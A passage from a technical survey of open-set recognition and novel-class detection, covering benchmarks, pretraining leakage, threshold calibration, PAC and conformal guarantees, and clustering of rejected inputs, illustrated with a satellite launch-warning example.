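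The correlation is somewhat surprising, because a network that fits its known classes very closely could have lost the information that distinguishes other classes. Vaze and colleagues explain it through calibration, the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right. Better classifiers should be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a more reliable warning. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because calibration concerns inputs from known classes and may not carry over to new ones.

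The correlation was weaker on ImageNet. Across several kinds of network, it was 0.88 when the new classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't. Within a single family of networks, it was at least 0.99.

### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

The standard datasets don't show why a network rejects an image, and better training doesn't fix this. A network trained on aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks might flag a porcupine because it belongs to a new class, or only because the photograph has unusual colours and textures. It is also unclear what a network could learn from just four classes about what a class is in general.

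Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which includes collections of birds, cars and aircraft. The classes in each collection are variants of one thing, such as species of bird, so the photographs look broadly alike and the classifier has to notice the differences that define a class.

In the bird collection, people had labelled each image for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues measured how similar the species are by comparing how often each attribute appears in each species. They treated 100 species as known and ranked the other 100 by similarity to them. The 32 least similar species form the easy split, and the remaining 68 form the hard one.

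The plain classifier had an AUROC of 88.3 on the easy birds and 79.3 on the hard ones. For aircraft, the scores were 90.7 and 82.3. In the benchmark's ImageNet part, which has 1,000 known classes, AUROC was 5 to 6 points lower on the hard split. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen new classes lowered it by only about 0.6 points. For a launch-warning system, this suggests that one new missile closely resembling an old one is a harder problem than a dozen varied new objects.

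Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each split of the ImageNet part and found that 53.4% of the easy "new" images and 41.6% of the hard ones showed an object from a known class. Some new labels overlapped with known ones, such as "rainbow lorikeet" with "lorikeet". Other images had a known object in the background. In a similar collection, a strong network was marked wrong for confidently identifying the oranges behind a fruit bat, while a weaker one was marked right because it labeled the bat a squirrel monkey with low confidence.

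If a perfect detector gave the mislabelled images the same scores as other known-class images, its AUROC on the easy split would be about 73 (0.466 × 100 + 0.534 × 50). The plain classifier scored 78.7, so part of its score must have come from failing to recognize known objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images from 64 new classes, and checked every image by hand.

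### Results in 2025 and 2026

The older benchmarks leave little room for improvement. SpHOR, a method from Bahavan and colleagues, scores 99.1 on house numbers and 84.1 on TinyImageNet. Its TinyImageNet score is only 1.1 points higher than that of the plain classifier from 2021.

SpHOR trains the embedding before the classifier. Each class has its own direction in the embedding space, and training pulls images towards the direction of their class while keeping the directions roughly at right angles to each other. *SmoothOperator* adds a refinement that pulls harder on images the network could easily confuse with another class. Results on the bird collection, all from the same type of network with the maximum logit as the score, vary widely:

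| Training | Pretraining | Source | Accuracy on known birds | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Places, without labels | *Open-Set Recognition* | 86.2% | 88.3 | 79.3 |
| Plain | ImageNet | Bahavan and colleagues | 85.2% | 83.2 | 74.0 |
| Plain | None | Bahavan and colleagues | 53.2% | 68.4 | 61.8 |
| SpHOR | ImageNet | Bahavan and colleagues | 90.8% | 91.7 | 83.3 |
| SpHOR | None | Bahavan and colleagues | 82.7% | 87.5 | 77.5 |
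| SpHOR with refinement | Places, with labels | *SmoothOperator* | 77.3% | 83.0 | 71.5 |

(Places is a large collection of photographs of scenes.)

SpHOR clearly beats plain training when both use the same pretraining. But the newest result in the table, from October 2026, is lower than both the 2021 baseline and the earlier paper's result for SpHOR without pretraining. Differences in set-up seem to matter at least as much as the method, so comparing scores across papers is risky. The best scores in *SmoothOperator* on the hard splits are only about 73 for birds, 78 for aircraft and 82 for cars, which means that roughly one pair in four or five is still in the wrong order.

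A good classifier helps with rejecting unknown classes, but newer evidence suggests that it isn't enough. Bahavan and colleagues also tested supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to give images of the same class similar embeddings. With ImageNet pretraining, the network trained this way was 7 points less accurate than the plain network on known birds, but its AUROC was 5 points higher on the easy split and 1 point higher on the hard one.

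At ImageNet scale, the choice of score matters too. With NINCO as the source of new classes, Rabinowitz and colleagues measured an OSCR of 62.5 for the maximum logit on an older network, ResNet-50, and 70.6 on a much stronger one, Hiera-H. Replacing the logit with their COSTARR score raised these to 69.9 and 81.2. A better score was thus worth about as much as a better network. (The highest softmax probability scored 76.0 on Hiera-H, still 5 points behind COSTARR.)

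Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more accurate networks missed fewer new-class images when the score was the highest softmax probability. When they instead used the best score for each network, those trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes all performed about equally well, whatever their accuracy.

No method is best on every test. In the wildlife study, PostMax had the highest AUROC of nine methods on African animals (94.2) but only the seventh highest on Swedish animals (80.6). Bisgin and colleagues trained networks to reject examples from extra classes. Most methods then did well on new images from those classes but tended to do poorly on classes absent from training, especially when these resembled the known classes.

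Results can be much worse outside photography. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scores on recordings of brain activity. Its new classes were four types of seizure too rare to train on, a more realistic choice than a random split. The best AUROC was 66, though the exact figures are uncertain because few patients had these types. When each of the common types was held out in turn, each score's average AUROC was between 54 and 58, barely above chance. A satellite's heat readings may have more in common with these recordings than with photographs of birds.

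### Pretraining leakage

Most current systems start from a network pretrained on a huge dataset. That dataset may include the classes that the test treats as new, a problem known as pretraining leakage. The classifier then already has features for objects that are supposed to be unfamiliar. Vaze and colleagues pretrained on Places instead of ImageNet because ImageNet contains birds, cars and aircraft. In their ImageNet test, one network whose pretraining data included the "new" classes did better than expected from its accuracy.

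In the bird results, ImageNet pretraining raised the plain network's AUROC on the easy split by 15 points and its accuracy on known birds by 32 points. Because pretraining made the network a much better classifier in general, the AUROC gain does not by itself show a large separate effect on rejection.

*Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) tested the effect of leakage by pretraining two networks, one on all of ImageNet and one on ImageNet without the classes later treated as new. Their results on a collection of office objects differed only marginally, even though the second network was also trained on fewer images. Bitterwolf and colleagues likewise found that pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet did not particularly help with new classes that the larger version contained.

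This kind of leakage therefore seems to inflate scores less than one might fear. Both checks are limited, though, because a network that has never seen a desk has probably seen tables, while a secret weapon might not closely resemble anything in a public dataset.

Leakage in later training can distort results more, and it doesn't always raise the score. In *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification*, BC, Chaudhary and Nepal (2026) built a system that recognizes individual cows by their muzzles and rejects unfamiliar ones. In an early version of their test, some "unfamiliar" cows had been in the training data, and some cows appeared under two names. The researchers had also used the test images to choose between versions of the network. With the threshold set to accept only 0.1% of unfamiliar cows, the system correctly identified 24% of familiar ones, and results varied widely between runs. Under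 a corrected protocol with separate groups of cows for training, setting the threshold and testing, it correctly identified 94%.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models are trained on images of most things people photograph, so testers can't easily avoid leakage by finding classes a model has never seen. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) therefore redefines an unknown class as one missing from the list of class names the user gives the model to choose from.

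One benchmark tested six models on each image twice, once with all 1,000 ImageNet class names on the list and once with the correct name removed. Every answer in the second test is wrong, so the model should reject it. The best AUROC for each model was between 80 and 85. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first test, only 46% to 58% of accepted answers were correct. For the best model, this works out to accepting wrong answers for about 53% of the images in the second test. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of accepted answers correct kept at most 11% of the correct answers.

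Adding more names to the list did not solve the problem, because the model then chose the wrong name more often. Miller and colleagues also tried adding random strings of letters for the model to choose when no name fit.

Evidence on how vision-language models compare with ordinary classifiers is mixed. In *Open Horizons*, CLIP had an AUROC of 84 to 88, depending on the score used, while two networks pretrained on ImageNet had 48 to 71. But on NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CLIP without further training was not competitive with ordinary ImageNet classifiers. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) offers a harder test, because earlier splits of ImageNet had become too easy. It divides groups of closely related classes, treating half of each group as known and half as new.

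All these tests measure whether a model detects that a name is missing. They don't show how it would handle an object that was also absent from its training data.

### Test conditions and real conditions

About half the inputs in a typical test come from new classes. The bird test has 2,884 images of known species and 2,910 of new ones, and each ImageNet split has 50,000 known and 50,000 new. In the launch example, the new-class share is 0.2%. AUROC, the detection rate and the false alarm rate don't depend on this share, but the proportion of alarms that are real does. Precision also depends on it, so Miller and colleagues' figures would change with a different mix of images.

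A good score also doesn't guarantee a good threshold. BC and colleagues compared two networks and set each threshold to accept 1% of unfamiliar cows. The network with the better scores accepted 2.44% of unfamiliar cows in the final test, while the other accepted 1.03%.

Results also depend on which new classes are chosen. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that nobody can randomly sample everything a system might encounter, so they recommend publishing results for each new class as well as an average. Their best detector missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, often classifying them as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it classified as bagels. They also tested plain black, white and grey images, like those a broken camera might produce. Some detectors that did well on photographs accepted all of these plain images as known classes.

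In all these benchmarks, the testers choose the new classes, either at random or by similarity. A state that wants to hide a new missile would instead look for a design that the classifier confuses with a known class. The classifier's worst results may therefore predict its performance against such an opponent better than its average results do.

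## Setting the alarm threshold and the open-category problem

A system that scores inputs for unfamiliarity also needs a threshold above which it flags them. Suppose the launch classifier's threshold gives a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. On an average day, it flags 1.9 of the 2 weapon tests and 49.9 of the 998 known-class detections. Only 1.9 of its 51.8 flags are real, or 3.7%. In general:

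share of flags that are real = (α × detection rate) / (α × detection rate + (1 − α) × false alarm rate)

If half of all inputs came from new classes, as in a typical benchmark, 95% of the same classifier's flags would be real.

A stricter threshold might catch only half of the weapon tests but have a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The system would then raise about one real and one false flag a day. Compared with the first threshold, it would miss 0.9 more tests a day and raise 48.9 fewer false flags. The first threshold is therefore better only if missing a test is more than about 54 times as bad as having to check a false flag.

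To make this comparison, operators need to know both error rates at each threshold. They can measure the false alarm rate by scoring known-class detections and counting how many exceed the threshold, but to measure the miss rate the same way they would need labelled examples of the new class. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that known-class data are enough to set a tolerable false alarm rate, but not to trade false alarms off against misses.

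### The open-category problem

In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) asked whether a system can guarantee that it will detect a chosen share, such as 95%, of the items from classes that nobody has labelled. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee holds with high probability and up to a small error. In one of their examples, a survey of freshwater insects, a scientist examines every specimen that the classifier flags.

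Their method needs a clean sample, which contains only known classes, and a mixed sample of unlabelled inputs, of which a share α belongs to new classes. For the satellite, the clean sample could be detections from before the foreign state began its tests, and the mixed sample could be detections from afterwards. The method also needs an unknown score for every input, which any rejection method can provide.

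Let F(x) be the share of inputs with a score of x or less. Because the mixed sample combines known and new classes,

F_mixed(x) = (1 − α) × F_known(x) + α × F_new(x)

and therefore

F_new(x) = (F_mixed(x) − (1 − α) × F_known(x)) / α

The two samples provide estimates of F_mixed and F_known. Anyone who also knows α can calculate the distribution of new-class scores without identifying any new-class inputs.

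For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 mixed detections come from new classes, so α is 0.2, and 730 of the 1,000 score 4 or less. In the clean sample, 90% of detections score 4 or less. The 800 known-class detections should then account for 720 of the 730, which leaves 10 from new classes. Those 10 are 5% of the 200, so a threshold of 4 catches 95% of new-class detections, with a false alarm rate of 10%.

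The operator chooses q, the share of new-class inputs that the system may miss. The algorithm picks the highest threshold at which the estimate of F_new is no more than q, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms. The estimate is the difference between two noisy curves, so it can be negative or fall where it should rise. Liu and colleagues tried smoothing it into a valid distribution, but this tended to set the threshold far too low. In one simulation with an α of 0.01, smoothing raised the average false alarm rate from 6.5% to 52%.

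The detection rate guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but a poor score causes more false alarms. If new classes got the same scores as known ones, the system would have to flag 95% of all inputs to catch 95% of those from new classes.

### How much data the guarantee needs

Liu and colleagues prove that the method detects a share of at least 1 − q − ε of new-class inputs, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if each sample contains n inputs and

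n > ½ × ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

Here ε allows for errors due to limited data. With q, ε and δ all at 0.05, the theorem promises a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. The amount of data this takes depends heavily on α:

| New-class share α | Inputs needed in each sample | New-class inputs in the mixed sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,900 | 3,900 |
| 0.1 | 315,000 | 31,500 |
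| 0.002 | 872 million | 1.7 million |

At 1,000 detections a day, the satellite would take about 2,400 years to collect 872 million. The number is so large because the method divides by α. With an α of 0.002, this multiplies any error in the two curves by about 500, so the theorem requires both curves to be accurate to within 0.005 percentage points.

The theorem requires more data than necessary, though. In a simulation with an α of 0.01, 10,000 inputs per sample achieved a result for which the theorem requires 6.4 million, about 640 times as many. If it overestimates by the same factor in the launch example, the satellite would still need almost four years of data.

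Liu and colleagues suggest enriching the mixed sample to raise α. The resulting threshold also works where α is lower, as long as the new classes stay the same. For instance, the operators could use only detections near the foreign state's test ranges. They would then need a clean sample from similar places, because the subtraction works only if known classes score alike in both samples.

### What the experiments found

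In their simulations, Liu and colleagues gave each input nine measurements, and new-class inputs had unusual values in three or four of them. The scores came from an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and scores inputs as more unusual if they are quickly separated from the rest. The target detection rate was 98%, but with an α of 0.01 and 100 inputs per sample, the method caught only 71% of new-class inputs on average. A shortfall is expected here because the mixed sample contains only about one new-class input. With 10,000 inputs per sample, the method caught 93%, and when α was also raised to 0.5, it caught 98%.

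They then tested the method on six standard datasets, including satellite measurements of land, handwritten digits and sensor readings from the space shuttle. With a target detection rate of 95%, false alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. Detection rates were close to the target on the three largest datasets and lower on the others.

The same group repeated these experiments in a longer version, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022). False alarm rates ranged from 0.06% to 85.05%, so the earlier range is too optimistic a guide to new problems. Both versions attribute the differences mainly to how well the scores separate known from new classes in each dataset.

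### The cost of not knowing the new-class share

The method needs α, which operators rarely know. Liu and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds with an upper bound on α, provided that new classes tend to score at least as high as known ones. But a higher estimate lowers the threshold. In the 2018 experiments, with a true α of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, overestimating it by 0.002 to 0.01 raised the detection rate by 1 to 5 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 1 to 33.6 points. In the 2022 version, the largest increase in the false alarm rate was 24.6 points.

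The effect is much worse when α is small. Suppose the satellite's operators don't know that α is 0.002 and use 0.1 to be safe. The theorem then requires 315,000 detections, which takes less than a year. But the method now calculates

(F_mixed − 0.9 × F_known) / 0.1 = 0.98 × F_known + 0.02 × F_new

The algorithm treats 100 of every 1,000 detections as weapon tests, although 98 of those 100 are ordinary. With q at 0.05, it searches for a threshold that catches 95% of this group, and any such threshold also catches about 95% of ordinary detections. The guarantee would hold, but it would be useless because the system would flag roughly 947 known-class detections a day.

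A much closer bound barely helps. If the operators used 0.004, twice the true value, half of the supposed weapon tests would be ordinary detections. Even with unlimited data and a score that separated the classes perfectly, the method would have to flag 90% of ordinary detections to catch 95% of the supposed tests.

Liu and colleagues suggest that operators might get a bound by inspecting a sample of the data. If an analyst checked 1,000 random detections and found 2 weapon tests, a standard 95% confidence interval for α would extend to about 0.007. That bound would produce a false alarm rate of at least 93%, again with a perfect score.

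Operators generally can't calculate a safe bound from unlabelled data either. Liu and colleagues explain in the 2022 version that any value above the true α fits the mixed sample equally well, because some ordinary inputs can always be counted as new. They cite a proof by Blanchard and colleagues that, under mild conditions, no method can give a useful upper bound on α that holds for every possible distribution.

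They therefore tested nine methods that don't guarantee a bound but estimate α as the smallest value that fits the data. Several were fairly accurate with enough data, and the resulting detection and false alarm rates came close to those obtained with the true α. But two methods tended to underestimate α, which sets the threshold too high and misses more new-class inputs. The tests used α values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so they provide little evidence about how the methods perform when α is 0.002.

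### Stable new classes and adversaries

The guarantee also assumes that future new-class inputs come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample. Liu and colleagues consider this reasonable for insect surveys but "not appropriate for adversarial settings", which they think need some other form of guarantee. An insect species doesn't change its appearance to avoid a classifier, but a state can modify a missile after the satellite's operators have set their threshold, or start testing a second weapon that was absent from the mixed sample.

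Changes in the known classes also cause errors. If hazy weather pushes an extra 0.2% of ordinary detections above some score, the number of detections above that score in the mixed sample rises by as much as it would with two more weapon tests a day, and the two causes can't be distinguished by subtraction.

### When detection is learnable at all

Most rejection methods learn only from known classes, without a mixed sample. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when this can work in principle. They call detection learnable if one algorithm, given enough known-class training data, can get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error for every combination of known and new classes in a specified range.

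If the range includes every possible combination, detection is not learnable. One reason is that known and new classes can overlap. Suppose brightness is the only measurement, and 10% of known-class detections and 40% of weapon tests have the same reading. If α is the share of all detections that are weapon tests, flagging that reading reduces total errors only if α × 40% > (1 − α) × 10%, or α > 0.2. Known-class data contain neither α nor the 40%, so collecting more of them can't show whether flagging the reading would reduce errors.

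Detection can be unlearnable even when the classes never overlap, because a finite training sample doesn't show exactly where the known classes end. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard neural networks and common scores such as the highest softmax probability, detection in this setting is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that this offers little practical reassurance.

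The positive results depend on narrower assumptions. For example, detection can be learnable if new classes always differ from known ones by some minimum distance. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere, and that new classes closely resembling known ones may not be learnable. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) extended the theory to commonly used performance measures and again found impossibility results.

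*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses a weaker standard of learnability, which lets the amount of training data needed vary from case to case without a fixed limit. Even by this standard, OOD detection is not always learnable when the known and new classes don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. It is learnable when a minimum distance separates them. The detector accepts an input if it lies within that distance of a training example and rejects it otherwise. With enough training data, it accepts nearly all inputs from known classes and never accepts one from a new class.

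Garov and Chaudhuri also found that detection is learnable without a minimum distance if the classes don't overlap and either the known or the new data have a sufficiently smooth distribution. They suggest that existing methods may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have properties like these. The operators of a warning system can't be sure that their own data will.

### Guarantees on false alarms

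Conformal methods guarantee the false alarm rate instead of the detection rate, so they need no examples of new classes. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how to turn any unknown score into a p-value. The designers set aside n known-class inputs that they didn't use for training, called the calibration set. For each new input,

p = (1 + number of calibration inputs with an equal or higher unknown score) / (n + 1)

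If 49 of 999 calibration inputs score higher than a new detection, its p-value is 50/1,000, or 0.05. A system that flags everything with a p-value of 0.05 or less will flag a known-class input with a probability of at most 5%. This holds for any score and any distribution, as long as the calibration inputs are representative of the known-class inputs that arrive later.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have drawn, but they have only one. With 999 calibration inputs, the actual false alarm rate will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%, or 37 to 64 false flags a day for the satellite. Bates and colleagues developed adjusted p-values that remain valid for most individual calibration sets. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to set a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below a limit with a chosen probability. To be 95%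 sure of a rate below 5% in this example, the designers would flag only detections that score above the 39th-highest calibration score, instead of the 50th.

A false alarm rate of 5% would still leave the satellite's operators with mostly false flags. Bates and colleagues also show how to control the false discovery rate, the average share of flags that are false. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which takes a batch of m inputs and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k/m times the chosen limit on the false discovery rate. It then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

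A method can meet this guarantee by flagging nothing. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) shows that almost nothing is flagged when new classes are rare. With 1,000 calibration inputs, no p-value can be lower than 1/1,001. For a batch of 1,000 inputs and a limit of 10%, the procedure must therefore flag either at least 10 inputs or none. Even if the score separates new-class inputs perfectly from the rest, the system will detect only 3.1% of them on average when the batch contains five, but all of them when it contains ten.

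Hennhöfer and Preisach give a formula for the number of calibration inputs at which the new-class inputs are enough by themselves to trigger a detection:

n + 1 ≥ m / (limit × number of new-class inputs in the batch)

For a day's 1,000 detections with two weapon tests and a limit of 10%, n must be at least 4,999. The satellite could collect that many known-class detections in about five days, which is far easier than meeting Liu and colleagues' requirement. But the score must also keep the false alarm rate as low as about 0.02%, or one false flag every five days, for 90% of flags to be real at a detection rate of 95%.

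A high AUROC does not guarantee such a low rate. In simulations by Hennhöfer and Preisach, scores with the same AUROC led to detection rates that differed by tens of percentage points.

The false discovery rate is also only an average, so a limit of 10% allows a system whose flags are all correct on nine days and all false on the tenth. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses this by bounding the share of false flags in the batch at hand.

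### Keeping the threshold valid during use

All these guarantees on false alarms assume that known-class inputs don't change after calibration. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) tested this assumption in 96 settings with images, text and documents. Thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate gave 19.4% on average, because the test data varied in slightly different ways than the training data did.

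Some detectors try to adapt by storing the most unusual inputs they receive as examples of new classes, then comparing later inputs with them. Balachandran found that this can make detection much worse when new-class inputs are rare and arrive in bursts, as weapon tests might. During a quiet period, the detector mistakenly stores unusual known-class inputs. Similar inputs then get higher unknown scores, so it stores more of them. In these conditions, over 90% of the stored "new" examples came from known classes, and AUROC fell by 0.163 on average. Balachandran's remedy is to choose what to store by comparing each input with a fixed set of known-class examples, which the detector's mistakes can't alter.

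Balachandran also developed a way to reset the threshold using the current unlabelled inputs, correcting for the estimated share of new-class inputs. It kept the false alarm rate within the 10% limit in all 1,695 tests where the data had drifted. Its typical detection rate was about two thirds that of a threshold set with labelled data.

Part of that loss is unavoidable. If new-class inputs look exactly like unusual known-class inputs, then unlabelled data can't show whether new classes have arrived or the known ones have changed. Balachandran proves that, in this worst case, a method without labels that respects a false alarm limit f can't have a detection rate above

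f / (α + f × (1 − α))

For the satellite, with an α of 0.002, this ceiling is 96% if the limit is 5%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% reduces the ceiling to 33%, which would make the flags far more useful.

Human labels can help separate the two explanations. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), experts label every flagged input and a small random share of the others. The method uses the random share to estimate how many new-class inputs the system misses, and adjusts the threshold accordingly. *ASAT* (2025) uses expert labels to update the score as well as the threshold, but its guarantees again assume that the distribution of new classes stays fixed.

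When a class is rare, the random checks take a long time to find a missed example. At a detection rate of 95%, the satellite misses one weapon test every ten days. If analysts checked 1% of unflagged detections, or about nine a day, they would find a missed test about once every 1,000 days.

### Choosing a threshold for a purpose

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of methods that detect unusual conditions facing software agents, recommends deciding what matters most before choosing a detector. The priority might be ranking inputs correctly, keeping false alarms below a set rate or raising the alarm quickly. The same detector scored best on both AUROC and the false alarm rate at a 95% detection rate for eight of the benchmark's nine kinds of anomaly, but for the ninth the best detector depended on the measure.

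Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, describe a threshold that suits a benchmark but not ecological work. Ecologists use plankton classifiers to estimate how common each species is. When Chen and colleagues set the threshold on softmax probability to catch 95% of unknown images, the system also rejected so many known organisms that these estimates became badly distorted on all three of their datasets.

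They then chose the threshold that gave the most accurate species proportions on separate validation data. On two datasets, this worked better than a threshold set to accept 95% of known images. On the third, the 95% rule was already close to the best. The approach depends on validation data that resemble what the system will encounter, which a warning system's designers can't ensure for new weapons.

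A system can also use different thresholds for different purposes. The satellite could store every detection above the looser threshold from the start of this section, about 52 a day, for analysts to study later. It could alert the person on duty only for detections above the stricter threshold, about two a day.

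## How rejected inputs are grouped into candidate classes

At the looser threshold, the satellite stores about 52 flagged detections a day, of which only about two are weapon tests. An analyst who opened the recordings one by one would mostly find hazy missiles and odd fires. But the weapon tests should resemble each other, so the next step is to look for groups of similar inputs among the flagged detections. Each group is a candidate class, which could be a new weapon or a set of ordinary detections that have something else in common.

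### Clustering a buffer

The simplest systems put rejected inputs in a buffer and look for clusters in it from time to time. Researchers built them for data streams such as network traffic, where inputs never stop arriving and no system can store them all. Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009), in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*, describe one called ECSMiner. With its default settings, it works as follows:

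1. The system trains a classifier on each labelled chunk of 2,000 inputs and keeps the six best classifiers. It also summarizes each chunk as about 50 clusters, storing little more than their centres and radii.
2. If a new input falls inside a cluster belonging to any of the six classifiers, they vote on its label. Otherwise it goes into the buffer.
3. When the buffer holds more than 50 inputs, the system groups them with k-means. This standard algorithm places a chosen number of centres, assigns each input to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.
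4. The system scores each group. If the groups with positive scores contain more than 50 inputs in total, and this is true for all six classifiers, it announces a new class.

The score compares two average distances:

score = (distance to the nearest known class − distance to other buffered inputs) / (the larger of the two)

A buffered weapon test that lies 8 units from the nearest known class and 2 from its neighbours in the buffer scores (8 − 2)/8, or 0.75. A hazy missile 3 units from known missiles and 6 from its buffer neighbours scores (3 − 6)/6, or −0.5. A new class therefore has to be both compact and far from the known classes.

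ECSMiner drops an input from the buffer once 2,000 more have arrived. For the satellite, that takes two days, so the buffer would never hold more than about four weapon tests and the system would never detect a new class. To collect 51 tests, the operators would have to keep detections for at least 26 days, even if the classifier flagged every test. The short limit makes more sense in the setting Masud and colleagues designed it for, where the true labels for all inputs arrive after a delay (1,000 inputs in their main experiments).

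On records of forest land, ECSMiner missed 0.2% of new-class inputs and wrongly classified 3% of known-class inputs as new. A version of an older algorithm, OLINDDA, missed 31% of new-class inputs. Masud and colleagues attribute this partly to OLINDDA's assumption that a new class is at least as dense as the normal data, so it can never recognize a sparser one. But ECSMiner doesn't separate new classes that arrive together. If two foreign states began testing new weapons at the same time, it would classify both weapons as "novel" until someone labelled them.

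de Faria, de Leon Ferreira Carvalho and Gama (2016), in *MINAS*, designed an algorithm that does separate them. MINAS represents each known class as a set of small clusters, typically 100. It clusters the buffer in the same way and keeps a new cluster only if it contains enough inputs and lies farther from the nearest existing cluster than its own inputs typically spread. If the distance to that existing cluster is below a second threshold, the new cluster becomes an extension of a known class. Otherwise it becomes a new class with a number for a name. Either way, later inputs that fall inside it get its label at once.

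The second threshold is hard to set. A hazy season might shift the readings of known missiles into a new cluster, which should extend the missile class, but a new weapon with a similar engine might form a cluster just as close to that class. de Faria and colleagues found that a low threshold creates many spurious classes, a high one merges real new classes into known ones, and no single value worked on most datasets. They therefore derived the threshold from the spread of the existing clusters. Even so, MINAS merged several new classes into known ones in one artificial stream. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) describes two later variants that add a further check on whether a cluster is a changed known class or a new one. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) points out a limit of this whole family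 of methods that no such check can fix, which is that they miss changes that never form a separate cluster.

Komorniczak (2026), in *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition*, tested how well MINAS and ECSMiner flag new classes in artificial data streams when neither is updated after initial training. When the classes were well separated, MINAS detected 80% to 87% of new-class inputs, with a false alarm rate of 2% to 3%. ECSMiner detected nearly all of them, but its false alarm rate was above 30%. When the classes overlapped, MINAS detected only about 5% of new-class inputs, while ECSMiner detected about half, with a false alarm rate of 27%. Buffer methods seem to depend heavily on measurements that already separate the classes.

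### Why clusters may not be classes

K-means groups whatever lies close together, for whatever reason. Suppose the satellite has two sensors, and the second reads 10 units hotter than the first. Two new weapons differ in burn time by 2 units. Each sensor records each weapon once, which gives four detections with the following temperature and burn time, relative to some reference:

- short-burning weapon: (0, 0) on the first sensor and (10, 0) on the second
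- long-burning weapon: (0, 2) on the first sensor and (10, 2) on the second

K-means groups inputs to minimize the total squared distance from each input to its group's centre. Grouping the detections by sensor gives a total of 4, because each lies 1 unit from its group's centre. Grouping them by weapon gives 100, because each lies 5 units away, so k-means sorts them by sensor. Dividing the temperatures by 10 first reduces the total for grouping by weapon to 1 and leaves the total for grouping by sensor at 4, so k-means then sorts the detections by weapon.

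The four unlabelled detections don't show which scale is right. Zhao, Wen and Han (2023) point out in *Learning Semi-supervised Gaussian Mixture Models for Generalized Category Discovery* that clustering without labels can produce several equally valid results, depending on the criterion. Labelled known classes supply a criterion. If the training data include known missiles recorded by both sensors, all with the same label, a network can learn that the 10-unit difference doesn't matter.

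Real data contain many such distractions. For medical images, *MedXplore* (He, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists reflections, differences between scanners, and the borders of the on-screen interface. For video, *Video Generalized Category Discovery* (Safaei and Patel, 2026) also lists background clutter and motion blur.

Vaze and colleagues found that clustering accuracy varied greatly with the kind of class. They ran plain k-means on embeddings from DINO, a network pretrained on a large image collection without labels. Clustering accuracy is the share of inputs grouped correctly when each cluster is matched to one true class so as to maximise that share. It was 84% on CIFAR-10, whose classes include aeroplanes and frogs, but only 13% on photographs of 196 types of car. Car photographs can form sensible groups by manufacturer, model or variant, and k-means has no information about which grouping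 the benchmark uses.

### Learning from known classes what a class is

*Learning to Discover Novel Visual Categories via Deep Transfer Clustering* (Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2019) used known classes to make clustering less ambiguous. It extended an older method that learns embeddings and groups at the same time. The older method starts from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its inputs. *Deep Visual Attention-Based Transfer Clustering* (2021) explains that deep transfer clustering instead starts from a classifier trained on the known classes. The classifier can ignore anything that doesn't help tell those classes apart, such as irrelevant background that an autoencoder would have to preserve to rebuild the input.

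The method then gives each unlabelled image a share in every group, based on how close the image is to the group's centre. It sharpens these shares and trains the network to match the sharper version. With two groups of equal size, for example, shares of 80% and 20% become 94% and 6%. Repeating this tightens the groups, but it also tightens wrong groups if the starting embeddings were poor. To steady the process, Han and colleagues average the network's outputs over successive rounds of training and train it to give similar outputs for altered copies of an image.

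*Automatically Discovering and Learning New Visual Categories with Ranking Statistics* (Han et al., 2020) introduced a method known as AutoNovel, which compares pairs of images instead of using group centres. The network first learns general visual patterns from all the images without using labels, then learns the known classes from their labels, and finally learns to group the unlabelled images. In this last stage, it guesses that two images share a class if the same features are strongest in both.

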